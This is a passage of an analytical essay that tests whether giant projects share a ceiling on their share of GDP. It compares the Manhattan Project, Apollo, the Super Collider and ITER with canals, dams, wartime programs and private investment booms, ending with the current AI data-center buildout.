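| Three largest projects, share of domestic discretionary spending | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| All projects in the inventory, share of nondefense research spending | 16% | 22% |
| All projects in the inventory, share of domestic discretionary spending | 2% | almost 4% |
| Three largest projects, share of GDP | 0.04% | 0.07% |

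The last row uses actual U.S. GDP for those years. Even with all three projects near full spending, together they would have taken less than 0.1% of GDP.

The administration proposed to avoid a conflict by increasing the whole science budget, so that smaller research could grow too. Moore and Webre showed what would happen if Congress protected the three largest projects but held down the total for general science, space and technology. Their figures for 1996 work out as follows:

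| Total for general science, space and technology | Budget | Three largest projects | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as the administration planned | $25.1 billion | $5.9 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Grows only with inflation | $20.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Stays frozen at the 1991 level | $16.5 billion | $5.9 billion | $10.6 billion |

Other science would have received about 25% less than planned if the total budget had kept up with inflation, and 45% less if Congress had frozen it. Both figures are measured against a plan that included a lot of growth. With an inflation-linked budget, other science would have had about as many dollars in 1996 as in 1991, but inflation would have reduced what they could buy. A freeze would have left other science with about $3.5 billion less than in 1991.

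A freeze or near-freeze was quite likely. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 had capped discretionary spending, so money for an overrun on the Super Collider had to come from other domestic programs. The Department of Energy was especially exposed because, under the administration's plan, its three largest civilian projects would grow from 10% of its civilian budget in 1990 to 28% in 1996, while its programs outside those projects would shrink by 30% after inflation. Many scientists had reason to see the Super Collider as a competitor for funding.

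This evidence suggests that the science budget set the limit. The gap between the administration's plan and an inflation-linked budget was about $5 billion in 1996, or 0.06% of GDP. With that additional amount, the country could have paid for the largest projects and all the planned smaller ones, and it had once spent a share of its income several times as large on Apollo alone. But the caps made Congress choose between programs within a much smaller total, and the Super Collider took up a large part of it.

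Congress sometimes imposed an explicit ceiling on a single project. In its appropriations for 1991, it limited the space station's budget to growth of 10% a year and a maximum of $2.6 billion a year. That maximum was about 0.04% of GDP, a tenth of Apollo's peak share. According to Moore and Webre, such a cap is meant to protect other research, but it raises a project's total cost by slowing it down.

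The science budget doesn't seem to have a fixed limit either. In the early 1980s, during the last years of shuttle development, the three largest projects took just over a quarter of civilian research spending, far more than the 15% planned for 1996. NASA's other research suffered, but Congress accepted this. Moore and Webre also caution that nobody can know whether smaller projects would have received the money without the large ones. Large projects may bring an agency money it would not otherwise get.

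The space station cost about four times as much a year as the Super Collider and was competing for money under the same caps. In June 1993 the House kept the station by one vote, 216 to 215, and the next day voted heavily against the Super Collider. Size alone therefore can't explain which project Congress cancelled. Tight budgets made large projects vulnerable, and the Super Collider's management problems and lack of foreign partners probably made it easier to give up.

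### ITER's cost and schedule

ITER has no single price, unlike Apollo or the Super Collider. Europe covers 45.6% of construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover 9.1% each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Members make about nine-tenths of these contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings instead of money. They receive credit for each component at a value the partners agreed in advance, whatever it costs to make. A magnet from Japan and one from Europe can therefore earn equal credit while costing their governments different amounts, and no central account records what all seven members have spent.

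Estimates of ITER's total cost differ widely, mainly because of how members' contributions are valued. In 2018 the ITER Organization, which runs the project, put construction at about $22 billion. That year Paul Dabbar, then the US Department of Energy's under secretary for science, told a Senate committee that it would cost $65 billion. The ITER Organization disputed the higher figure, which the department had apparently reached by scaling up the cost of the American contribution. On that basis a 9.1% share would be worth $5.9 billion. Scaling up in this way applies American prices to every member, which probably overstates the total. Using the agreed credits instead can understate it, because they don't rise when a component turns out to be harder to make.

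European costs have since moved towards the American estimate. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. If that is 45.6% of the total, the whole project costs about €57 billion, which is close to $65 billion at 2025 exchange rates. But scaling up one member's cost has the same weakness as before, and Europe's figure may include non-construction expenses.

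The official figures for the latest increase are also hard to reconcile. *ITER's new project baseline*, by the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, puts the additional cost of the schedule proposed in 2024 at €5 billion. Europe's share of that should be about €2.3 billion, a little over half of the €4.2 billion increase that the auditors found, so the two figures must cover different things. Adding €5 billion to the earlier official total gives roughly €25 billion for all seven members, slightly less than the auditors' figure for Europe alone.

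In 2016, ITER's members planned to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that will fuel the reactor, would begin in 2035. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) reported that the project was 15 years late and that construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, from the 2010 estimates. The 2024 schedule delays deuterium-tritium operation to 2039. It also drops the early, limited first plasma in favor of a more complete machine, which should run its magnets at full energy in 2036.

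Progress has been better since then. According to ITER (2025), the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and below its planned cost in 2024 and 2025, and its council was still working to that schedule in June 2026. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections in July 2026, almost six months early, and the seventh in late November (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). The remaining two are due by mid-2027. These results are encouraging, but they are measured against a plan only two years old that already includes the earlier delays.

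### ITER's share of GDP

The true peak-year share cannot be calculated without a complete account, but an average gives the right scale. There are 33 years from 2007, when Europe set up its ITER agency, through 2039, when the fuel stage is planned. Spread evenly over those years, €25.8 billion is about €0.8 billion a year. The European Union's budget for 2021 to 2027 sets aside €5.6 billion, which is also about €0.8 billion a year. The table divides average annual costs by approximate GDP in 2025.

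| Who pays, and which estimate | Average annual cost | GDP in 2025 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, latest estimate (€25.8 billion) | €0.8 billion | €18.5 trillion | 0.004% |
| All members, official estimate (about €25 billion) | $0.9 billion | $84 trillion | 0.001% |
| All members, US Department of Energy estimate ($65 billion) | $2.0 billion | $84 trillion | 0.002% |

Spending in the busiest years must have been above these averages. If Europe spent three times its average in one year, the share would still be 0.013%. Using the American estimate instead of the official one changes ITER's share of the members' combined GDP by about 0.001 percentage points.

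The auditors nevertheless doubted whether the European Union could finance its commitments. Their concern makes sense only in relation to the Union's budget, which is about 1% of its members' national income and has limits that governments agree on seven years in advance. ITER takes just under 0.5% of that budget. As with the Super Collider, a cost that is negligible for the economy can be difficult for the budget that has to cover it.

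### Whether sharing costs raises the limit

The Department of Energy also planned to share the cost of the Super Collider. It wanted $1.7 billion from foreign countries, about a fifth of its 1991 estimate. By September 1992 it had about $15 million, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). More than $1 billion of the rest would have to come from Japan, since Western European countries had committed most of their physics money to CERN, their shared laboratory near Geneva. Japanese officials wanted to see strong support from Congress and the president before deciding, but Congress was reluctant to pay more for a project that nobody else was supporting. By January 1993 the department was confident of getting only $400 million from abroad.

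The Japanese were also considering whether the Super Collider could become an international project instead of an American one. By then the United States had chosen the site and the design and was already building it. A country that joins at that stage can reduce the host's bill, but it gets little say in the project and few of the contracts. Moore and Webre had suggested more equal partnerships for future projects. They expected these to cost American taxpayers less, but the United States would have to give up some control and some of the work.

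Partners can also make a project harder to cancel. Moore and Webre note that ending the space station would have broken international commitments and damaged American prestige. The Super Collider had much weaker international commitments. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb point out in their history of the Super Collider that CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a smaller accelerator with a similar purpose, survived even though its estimated cost grew from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The comparison is imperfect because CERN used an existing tunnel and had to find much less money. But ITER has also survived an overrun and a delay that would have been very dangerous for a project depending on one legislature's annual vote.

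Each partner's smaller bill helps explain why ITER has continued. Even if the American estimate of $65 billion for the total cost is right, the United States would pay an average of about $0.2 billion a year. That is less than half of what it spent on the Super Collider in 1993, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation. A member that left ITER would save relatively little and lose access to the results of everyone else's spending.

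Sharing a project adds costs, particularly when members contribute in kind. Members want contracts for their own industries, so several countries may have to learn to make the same difficult part. Factories in South Korea and Europe both built sections of ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, and these had to fit together precisely in France. ITER's director-general describes repairs to the joints of the vessel sections and to cooling pipes on the thermal shield (Barabaschi 2025). When one member delivers late, the others can't easily switch to another supplier, and the central organization has to keep paying its staff while it waits.

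It's hard to tell how much of ITER's overrun comes from these arrangements, because ITER is the first machine of its kind, and inflation and supply problems have also raised its cost. The Super Collider's cost estimate doubled in six years with almost no foreign involvement, so a project with a single owner can also overrun. Payment in kind can save money. The Super Collider laboratory valued one accelerator component at $7.7 million and arranged to buy it from China for $3.2 million, counting the difference as a Chinese contribution. The case that sharing causes delay is stronger, because seven governments have to agree on major changes and many components depend on one another.

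Cost sharing has probably allowed ITER to become more expensive than any one member would have accepted alone, but each member's own budget still limits the project. In 1998 the partners at the time had a complete design for a larger ITER, but they decided they could not afford it and asked for one at about half the cost. The United States left the project soon afterwards and returned in 2003, when the smaller machine was ready to build.

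## Whether the projects share a common ceiling

The decision to halve ITER's size shows that budgets can limit a large project, but a common ceiling would have to stop different projects at about the same share of national income. The table compares the peak-year shares of all four projects.

| Project | Peak-year share of GDP | Share of government outlays | Outcome | Why spending ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
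| Manhattan Project | 0.39% (1945) | 0.9% | First atomic bombs | The war ended and a civilian agency took over |
| Apollo | 0.42% (1967), after 0.50% in 1964 | 2.1%, after 2.7% in 1964 | Six Moon landings | NASA met the goal, then cancelled three more landings |
| Super Collider | 0.008% (1993) | 0.04% | About a fifth built | Congress cancelled it over cost and management |
| ITER (Europe's part) | 0.004% on average, perhaps 0.013% at peak | About 0.01% on average | Under construction | Spending continues |

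For ITER, the outlays figure covers all government spending in the European Union, about half of GDP, because the Union's own budget is tiny compared with those of the member governments.

### Two projects near 0.4%

The four projects don't cluster around a common share of national income. The Manhattan Project and Apollo reached nearly the same share, but the Super Collider reached only about a fiftieth of it, and Europe's part of ITER between a hundredth and a thirtieth.

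The Super Collider and ITER are consistent with a ceiling, but they are not evidence for one, because cheaper projects would stay below an upper limit anyway. Only a project that grows until something stops it can show where a limit lies, and none of the four projects grew towards 1% of GDP and met resistance there. Congress stopped the Super Collider at 0.008%. Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo fell from around 0.4% mostly because the expensive construction was over.

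The remaining match, between the two largest projects, could easily be a coincidence. Suppose the peak share of a giant American project could fall anywhere from 0.1% to 1% of GDP, with equal chances for equal ratios, so that a share between 0.1% and 0.2% is as likely as one between 0.4% and 0.8%. Two such projects would have peak shares as close as 0.39% and 0.42% about 6% of the time. With Apollo's 1964 share of 0.50% in place of the 1967 figure, the chance rises to about 20%. The match also depends on the measure. Apollo took more than twice the Manhattan Project's share of federal outlays, and its cumulative share was at least twice as large. Because the projects agree on only one of these three measures, the match is weaker evidence of a common ceiling than the 6% suggests.

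The two projects also had a lot in common apart from any ceiling. The Congressional Research Service points out that both were responses to a perceived threat from a rival power, had a single clear goal, and produced technology for the government's own use. Both were American, and their spending peaked 22 years apart. If similar pressures on the same government led to similar spending, the second project adds little evidence for a ceiling beyond what the first provides.

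### What four famous projects can show

Other famous projects could have served as the examples. Olson's list of large projects has twelve entries that cost $10 billion or more, including the Great Wall of China and the Global Positioning System. The list has the Manhattan Project and Apollo on it but not the Super Collider or ITER. The largest entry is the US Interstate Highway System at $500 billion, two and a half times the figure for Apollo. Over roughly 25 years to 1980, that is $20 billion a year, compared with $14 billion a year for Apollo over 14 years. These inflation-adjusted numbers are rough, but a rule of thumb based on highways might have been different.

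Famous projects also tend to be expensive in dollar terms or technically dramatic, which biases comparisons of them toward rich countries. A canal that takes several percent of a small country's income rarely appears in them.

Even a random sample of four projects would be weak evidence about an upper limit. For example, one population of projects might have a ceiling at 1% of GDP, with projects spread evenly between zero and 1%. Another might have no ceiling. If its smallest project takes 0.1% of GDP and each doubling of the share halves the number of projects that reach it, then half reach 0.2%, a quarter reach 0.4% and a tenth reach 1%.

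Let F(x) be the fraction of projects that take x percent of GDP or less. The chance that n independent projects all stay at or below x is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. The typical record, meaning the median, is the value of x that makes this chance one half:

F(x)ⁿ = 1/2

In the first population F(x) = x, and in the second F(x) = 1 − 0.1/x. Solving for x gives these records:

| Number of projects | Typical record with a ceiling at 1% | Typical record with no ceiling |
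|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 0.93% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.97% | 2.9% |
| 40 | 0.98% | 5.8% |

With four projects, the population without a ceiling typically has the lower record. One in ten of its projects passes 1%, but four chosen at random will all stay below that level about two times in three. The difference between the populations becomes obvious only with ten or twenty projects, when the record has almost stopped rising in the population with a ceiling but is still rising in the other.

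Even if a ceiling exists, the four real records are not evidence that it is 1%. For values spread evenly below a limit, the usual way to estimate the limit is to multiply the highest value by (n + 1)/n. With four cases, this gives a ceiling of 0.53% using 0.42% for Apollo, or 0.63% using 0.50%. The real shares are far from evenly spread, so neither estimate is very reliable, but 1% has no better basis. Adding more cases would improve the estimate far more than using a better formula.

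### Canals and dams in small economies

Small countries sometimes build projects that are enormous relative to their economies, but foreign money complicates the comparison. If a partner pays for a project and recovers the cost from its own customers, the host country hasn't given up the income. A loan that the host must repay only moves the cost to later years. Subtracting new foreign loans from peak-year spending therefore gives a cautious figure for what the country put in.

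**The Panama Canal expansion** is the clearest counterexample to a 1% ceiling. It added a larger set of locks and cost $5.25 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Panama Canal*. Panamanians approved the plan in a 2006 vote, even though the International Monetary Fund's *Panama* (2006) had put the estimated cost at more than 30% of one year's GDP.

The IMF's *Panama 2012 Article IV Consultation* (2013) puts spending on the expansion at 0.6% of GDP in 2009, 3.6% in 2010 and 5.2% in 2011, or about $1.6 billion. The 2011 figure is probably a little too high, because from 2010 onwards the line for the expansion is identical to the canal authority's entire capital spending. With the IMF's projections, that line adds up to about $7 billion by 2015, a third more than the project's reported cost of $5.25 billion. Scaling it down to the reported cost gives a peak of 3.9% of GDP. Imports for the expansion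 alone came to $1.19 billion in 2011, also 3.9% of GDP, so the true peak was probably between 4% and 5%.

That is roughly ten times Apollo's share. The canal authority's foreign debt rose by $600 million in 2011, or 2% of GDP. Subtracting that increase still leaves between 1.9% and 3.2% of GDP. The authority could afford this because its revenue was 7.6% of GDP, and it also paid 3.4% of GDP to the government that year. The expansion had one owner, one site and one goal, so it fits any reasonable definition of a single project.

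**The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam**, on the Blue Nile, is a better test of what a country will pay without foreign loans. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2013 Article IV Consultation* (2013) gives the government's estimate of the dam's total cost, which was equal to 10% of GDP for the fiscal year 2012/13. Ethiopia intended to finance all of it domestically and seems to have done so. When the dam opened in 2025, officials told Capital Ethiopia (2025) that loans from the state-owned Commercial Bank of Ethiopia had covered over 91% of the cost. Bond sales and gifts from the public covered most or all of the rest.

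The dam's peak-year share is uncertain without annual accounts. Its cost, 10% of Ethiopia's 2012/13 GDP, averages 0.7% a year over the 14 years of construction. If most of the work had taken seven years, the average would be 1.4%. Ethiopia's economy was growing quickly, so spending in the later years took a smaller share of GDP than these averages imply, and early spending could have taken a larger one. The dam's peak-year share very likely exceeded Apollo's 0.42% and may have exceeded 1%.

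Public investment in Ethiopia was squeezing credit for the rest of the economy, according to the IMF's *The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia 2014 Article IV Consultation* (2014). In the first ten months of 2013/14, state-owned companies borrowed about 4% of GDP from the banking system, not counting money for the dam that came from outside the banks. The IMF also simulated different ways to pay for the country's whole investment program. Borrowing from domestic banks reduced private investment and pushed up inflation at first, while commercial loans from abroad avoided these effects but left the country with more foreign debt. Foreign lending makes a high share easier to reach, which is a good reason to report Panama's figure with and without it, but Ethiopia kept building the dam largely without foreign loans.

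**The Itaipú Dam**, on the border between Paraguay and Brazil, looks like the most extreme case. Country Studies' *Itaipú, Yacyretá, and Corpus*, from a series of country handbooks hosted by the US Library of Congress, puts the cost at $19 billion but notes that nobody calculated an exact figure. Paraguay's GDP was about $3.4 billion in 1986, according to Country Studies' *The Economy*. The dam therefore cost more than five times Paraguay's annual output.

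Paraguay didn't pay for the Itaipú dam. Country Studies' *International Factors and the Economy* says Brazil financed it because Paraguay had no means of contributing. Brazilian companies also did about three-quarters of the work and supplied nearly all the steel, cement and machinery, although Paraguay had been formally promised half the contracts. The buyers of the electricity have repaid the construction debt, and Global Infrastructure Hub's *Itaipu Hydroelectric Dam* reports that about 85% of the output goes to Brazil. Although Itaipú is a single project, its cost as a share of Paraguay's income should therefore be left out of the comparison.

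It makes more sense to divide the cost by Brazil's GDP, which was roughly $240 billion in 1980. Spread evenly over the twelve years from 1973 to 1984, $19 billion is about 0.7% of that GDP a year. If it had all been spent in the five main construction years, 1978 to 1982, the share would have been 1.6% a year. The $19 billion may include interest, and Brazil was borrowing heavily abroad, so its own contribution in those years could have been much smaller. Still, Brazil, which already had one of the dozen or so largest economies in the world, probably spent a larger share of its income on one dam than the United States spent on Apollo.

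### Wartime and Cold War programs

The B-29 Superfortress, the long-range American bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, cost more than the bombs themselves. *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?*, on the enthusiast website Nuclear Companion, estimates that 3,943 aircraft cost $3.7 billion. If the Air Forces had spent 39% of this in fiscal year 1945, the same proportion as the Manhattan Project, the bomber's peak-year cost would have been 0.65% of GDP and 1.6% of federal outlays. If they had spent 60% that year, it would have been 1.0% of GDP.

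The estimate may be too high, or may include factories and later modifications. One version of the aircraft cost $618,045 with its engines and equipment, and at that price the whole fleet would have cost $2.4 billion. If that spending had been spread over time as the Manhattan Project's was, it would have peaked at 0.43% of national income, still slightly above the Manhattan Project's share.

It is harder to say whether the B-29 was a single project. One service ordered one type of aircraft for one main purpose, but most of the money paid for thousands of copies. Development had cost only about $9 million before the first flight. The military cancelled orders for another 5,092 bombers when the war ended, so the size of the program depended on military demand rather than on a limit to what the country could pay.

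The B-29 program also overlaps with the Manhattan Project. Brookings excludes from the bomb's cost the $76 million (in 1996 dollars) that the Army Air Forces spent modifying 46 B-29s for atomic missions and training and supporting their crews. Counting the bombs and the entire bomber fleet as one weapon would put the combined peak at about 1% of GDP. That would be an odd definition, since most B-29s carried ordinary bombs, but it shows how much the peak depends on what is counted as one project.

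American spending on nuclear weapons in the 1950s took a larger share of national income. The Atomic Energy Commission spent roughly $1.9 billion in fiscal year 1954, about 0.5% of GDP, though some of this went to civilian research. Bombers and missiles cost much more than warheads. If nuclear forces had kept the 30% share of defense spending that Carey used for 1947 to 1952, they would have cost about 3% of GDP in the later 1950s, when total defense spending was around 10%. Nuclear forces were an industry rather than a single project, but the estimate suggests that the United States could devote more than 1% of its income to one kind of technology for years at a time.

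The Soviet atomic bomb project is the hardest case to measure. Like the Manhattan Project, it had one authority and one goal, but the state set prices and prisoners did much of the construction, so a total in rubles would be a poor measure of the real cost. The size of the economy allows a rough guess. Most estimates put Soviet output in the late 1940s at between a quarter and a third of American output, so an effort as large as the Manhattan Project would have taken between 1.2% and 1.6% of Soviet GDP in its peak year. The Soviet project may have needed less, because the Soviet Union had stolen American designs and knew that a bomb would work. To stay below 0.42%, though, it could have used at most about a third of the Manhattan Project's resources.

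The International Space Station, by contrast, is far below any proposed ceiling. Olson lists its cost as $150 billion. Even if the United States had paid the whole amount over ten years, each year's spending would have been about 0.07% of American GDP in 2018. Several countries shared the cost over a much longer period.

| Project | A single project? | Who paid | Approximate peak-year share of GDP |
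|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal expansion | Yes | Panama's canal authority, partly with foreign loans | 4–5% (1.9–3.2% without new foreign loans) |
| Renaissance Dam | Yes | Ethiopia's state bank and public | Probably 0.7–1.4% |
| Itaipú, for Paraguay | Yes | Brazil | Close to zero |
| Itaipú, for Brazil | Yes | Brazil, partly with foreign loans | Perhaps 0.7–1.6% |
| B-29 bomber | Arguable | United States | 0.4–1.0% |
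| US nuclear forces, later 1950s | No | United States | Perhaps 3% |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Yes | Soviet Union | Unknown, possibly above 1% |
| International Space Station | Yes | United States and partners | Below 0.1% |

Only Panama's figure comes from annual accounts, and it is enough to disprove a universal ceiling of 1%. The other figures are too uncertain to show whether a particular project passed 1%, but several of the projects probably passed 0.42%.

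### Narrowing the claim to research in large economies

A defender of the ceiling could say it was meant only for research projects in large economies. Canals and dams use familiar technology and earn money once they are finished. Panama could borrow against future tolls, but a Moon landing produces no revenue to repay lenders. A small country can also buy most of what it needs from abroad. Imports for the canal's expansion made up three-quarters of the canal authority's capital spending in 2011, whereas the United States could not have imported most of Apollo.

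These differences are real, and someone could have pointed them out before looking at the counterexamples, but they don't quite support the narrower rule. If the limit depends on revenue, it should apply to every project without revenue. The B-29 earned nothing and probably took a larger share of national income than the Manhattan Project. A defender of the rule has to exclude the B-29 as production, but the Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on factories. Calling one program research and the other production is reasonable when describing their purpose, but much less so when asking how much of its economy a country will commit.

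The restriction to large economies is also less helpful than it seems. The Panamanian and Ethiopian cases are already excluded because neither was a research project, and the restriction suggests a different explanation for the low shares. A dam costs billions of dollars wherever it stands, so it takes a much larger share of a small economy. Olson puts China's Three Gorges Dam at $25 billion, about five times the early estimate for Ethiopia's. Spread over some 15 years of construction, that is between 0.1% and 0.2% of China's 2000 GDP a year, well below the likely share for the Ethiopian dam. China's share would have been low even without a ceiling, because its economy in 2000 was more than twenty times the size of Ethiopia's in 2012/13.

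The same may be true of research. One percent of American GDP is now about $300 billion a year, and very few scientific goals have needed anything close to that. If large economies have lacked projects that were both expensive enough and worth doing, their largest projects will keep taking a small share of GDP until such a project comes along, and that share won't show how much they could spend.

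So far, narrowing the rule has mostly fitted the claim to its cases. Excluding canals, dams, bombers and permanent weapons programs leaves the original four projects, the space station and the Soviet bomb. Only the Manhattan Project and Apollo have a documented share of national income above 0.1%, and those two suggested the rule. The Soviet project is the only case that could test it, because it was a research effort in a large economy outside the United States, and it may well have taken more than 1%.

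## Private investment booms as a share of GDP

Private companies have several times invested more than 1% of GDP a year in one kind of infrastructure. American railway companies did so for much of the late nineteenth century, and technology companies are doing so now with data centers. These booms show how much of its output a large economy can put into one technology, which rules out some possible reasons for a ceiling on single projects. But no single authority is behind such a boom, so even a very high share of GDP doesn't refute the ceiling itself, whereas the Panama Canal expansion does.

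### Canals, railways, electricity and telecoms

Most of the averages below come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Columbia Business School professor's study for a Brookings conference in September, or from its March draft. The canal figure is a rough calculation based on historical estimates that American canal spending totaled about $70 million over the ten years from 1834, when annual GDP was around $1.5 billion.

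| US boom | Years | Average share of GDP | Peak-year share | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 1834–1844 | About 0.5% | Unknown | Mostly state governments |
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% | About 6% | Private companies, with some federal help |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Unknown | Mostly private companies |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.0–1.6% | Unknown | Governments |
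| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8–1.1% | 1.2% (2000) | Private companies |

Canals took a much smaller share of GDP than railways, and they weren't really a private boom. The transcontinental railways weren't purely private either. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that they had government loans and land grants from the start. Electrification and telecoms are clearer examples of private investment, but both averaged only about 1% of GDP.

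Small differences between these booms mean little. Between the March and September versions, Van Nieuwerburgh raised the telecoms average from 0.8% to 1.1% and cut the highways average from 1.6% to just over 1%. He said in an October interview that the historical figures were compiled on different bases (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026).

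The averages also include investment that companies would have made without a boom. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, puts the telecoms peak at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, only 0.4 percentage points above its late-1990s level. People always need houses, so housing investment was already 5.1% of GDP in 2002, before it reached 6.6% in 2005.

### Why railway figures range from 2% to more than 6%

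The same railway boom can have averaged 2.2% of GDP and peaked at 6%. The average covers two decades, including the depression after 1873, and by 1875 American companies were laying about a quarter as much track a year as in 1872. Higher figures usually describe the peak year. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, divides spending in each boom's most expensive year by that year's GDP. Fortune (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, was about a fifth of the railways' peak and had already passed the telecoms peak. If the telecoms peak was 1.2%, the railway peak must have been at least 6%, about fourteen times Apollo's.

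Van Nieuwerburgh's figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes, so the true average was probably above 2.2%. The GDP figures are also uncertain, because official American accounts begin only in 1929 and economists have had to reconstruct earlier ones. Other countries had sharper booms. Railway investment in Britain is estimated at around 7% of GDP in 1847, the height of its railway mania.

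Investment booms have ended at very different shares of GDP. Telecoms investment began to fall after reaching 1.2% of GDP, and housing after 6.6%. According to Tiarsmith's *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (2026), Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873 after lending heavily to railways, and the crash bankrupted more than 100 of them and led to a five-year depression. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* places the canal mania of the 1830s in the same pattern of excessive investment followed by a market correction. Investors seem to have pulled back when they stopped believing in the returns, and there is no sign that any particular share of GDP triggered this.

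### Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for AI starts from the cost of one campus. A campus that draws 200 megawatts needs about $2.2 billion for buildings, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The total is $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt.

The number of computers depends on the power supply. Cooling and other overheads leave about 167 of the 200 megawatts for computing, enough to run roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's AI chips. At about $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, more than half the price of the campus. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, so $41 billion is probably about right.

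The number of gigawatts is much less certain. The United States now has about 57 gigawatts of data centers (Schneider 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*). In Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, companies finish another 183 gigawatts between 2025 and 2032 and 117 gigawatts after that. The model already assumes that the other 227 gigawatts, over 40% of the pipeline, are never completed.

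At $41 billion a gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The $10.3 trillion total is higher because it includes spending by 2032 on projects that companies complete later. Over eight years, that is about $1.3 trillion a year, or an average of 3.63% of GDP by Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation.

The March draft's total was much lower, at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. It used the same cost per gigawatt and assumed slightly more finished capacity, 200 gigawatts instead of 183. The whole increase since March therefore seems to come from counting early spending on projects due after 2032. Including that spending is reasonable, since companies have to pay for construction before a site opens, but it makes the estimate depend on plans for data centers that won't open for at least six years.

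Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the AI buildout would be larger relative to the economy than any earlier American infrastructure boom, including the canals. In *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026), he calls it 50% larger than the railways, which came second. That figure compares the railways' average over 21 years, with a deep slump in the middle, to AI's average over eight years of projected growth. To beat the railways' best year, AI investment would have to exceed about 6% of GDP.

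The projected infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, about 9% of GDP, to earn a 10% return. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, have combined revenues of around $100 billion a year. Schneider reports Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation that these would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach that level. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks strong demand could support the investment but expects that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply".

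### What companies have spent so far

Nearly all of the $10.3 trillion has yet to be spent. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Together they spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for 2026. Even if all of this had gone into American AI data centers, it would be only about an eighth of the total. Companies would still have to spend around $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, or about 4% of GDP.

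The table separates actual spending from projections. It also shows how much the share depends on what each estimate includes.

| What the estimate includes | Period | Amount per year | Share of US GDP | Spent or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related computing infrastructure in the US | Early 2026 | About $0.25 trillion | 0.8% | Spent |
| Data centers, computers and communications equipment, above trend | Third quarter of 2026 | About $0.4 trillion | 1.3% | Spent |
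| All data centers, computers and communications equipment | Autumn 2026 | $0.84 trillion | 2.5% | Spent |
| Five hyperscalers, worldwide | 2025 | Over $0.4 trillion | 1.4% | Spent |
| Five hyperscalers, worldwide | 2026 | Over $0.8 trillion | About 2.5% | Partly projected |
| AI-related investment in the US | 2026 | $0.58 trillion | 1.8% | Projected in August |
| Hyperscalers, worldwide | 2027–2029 | Not given | About 3% | Projected |
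| Van Nieuwerburgh's central case | 2025–2032 | $1.3 trillion | 3.63% | Mostly projected |

The lowest figure is from Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, an analysis for Epoch AI. All American computing infrastructure took about 1.5% of GDP in early 2026, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022, and Juniewicz attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI. To isolate AI spending, Epoch AI extends the earlier trend in spending on computers, counts only the spending above it, and adds data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The method could undercount AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI ones, or overcount it if ordinary spending has also grown.

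*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses a similar method and later data. Total investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP by autumn, 1.3 percentage points above its 2015–2022 trend. The above-trend figure is the best evidence that the AI boom itself has passed 1% of GDP, because it leaves out the computers that companies would have bought anyway. Apricitas gives 3.5% of GDP for data centers, computers and software together, but much of that software is unrelated to AI.

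Hyperscaler spending is easier to find in company accounts than American investment in AI, but the two aren't the same. Hyperscalers also spend on ordinary cloud services, Amazon's warehouses and projects abroad. Epoch AI assumes about 70% of their capital expenditure is in the United States, which would reduce the $800 billion for 2026 to $560 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. Goldman Sachs put AI investment in the country at a similar $581 billion, according to Yicai's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI finance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend $670 billion in 2026, well below Van Nieuwerburgh's later figure.

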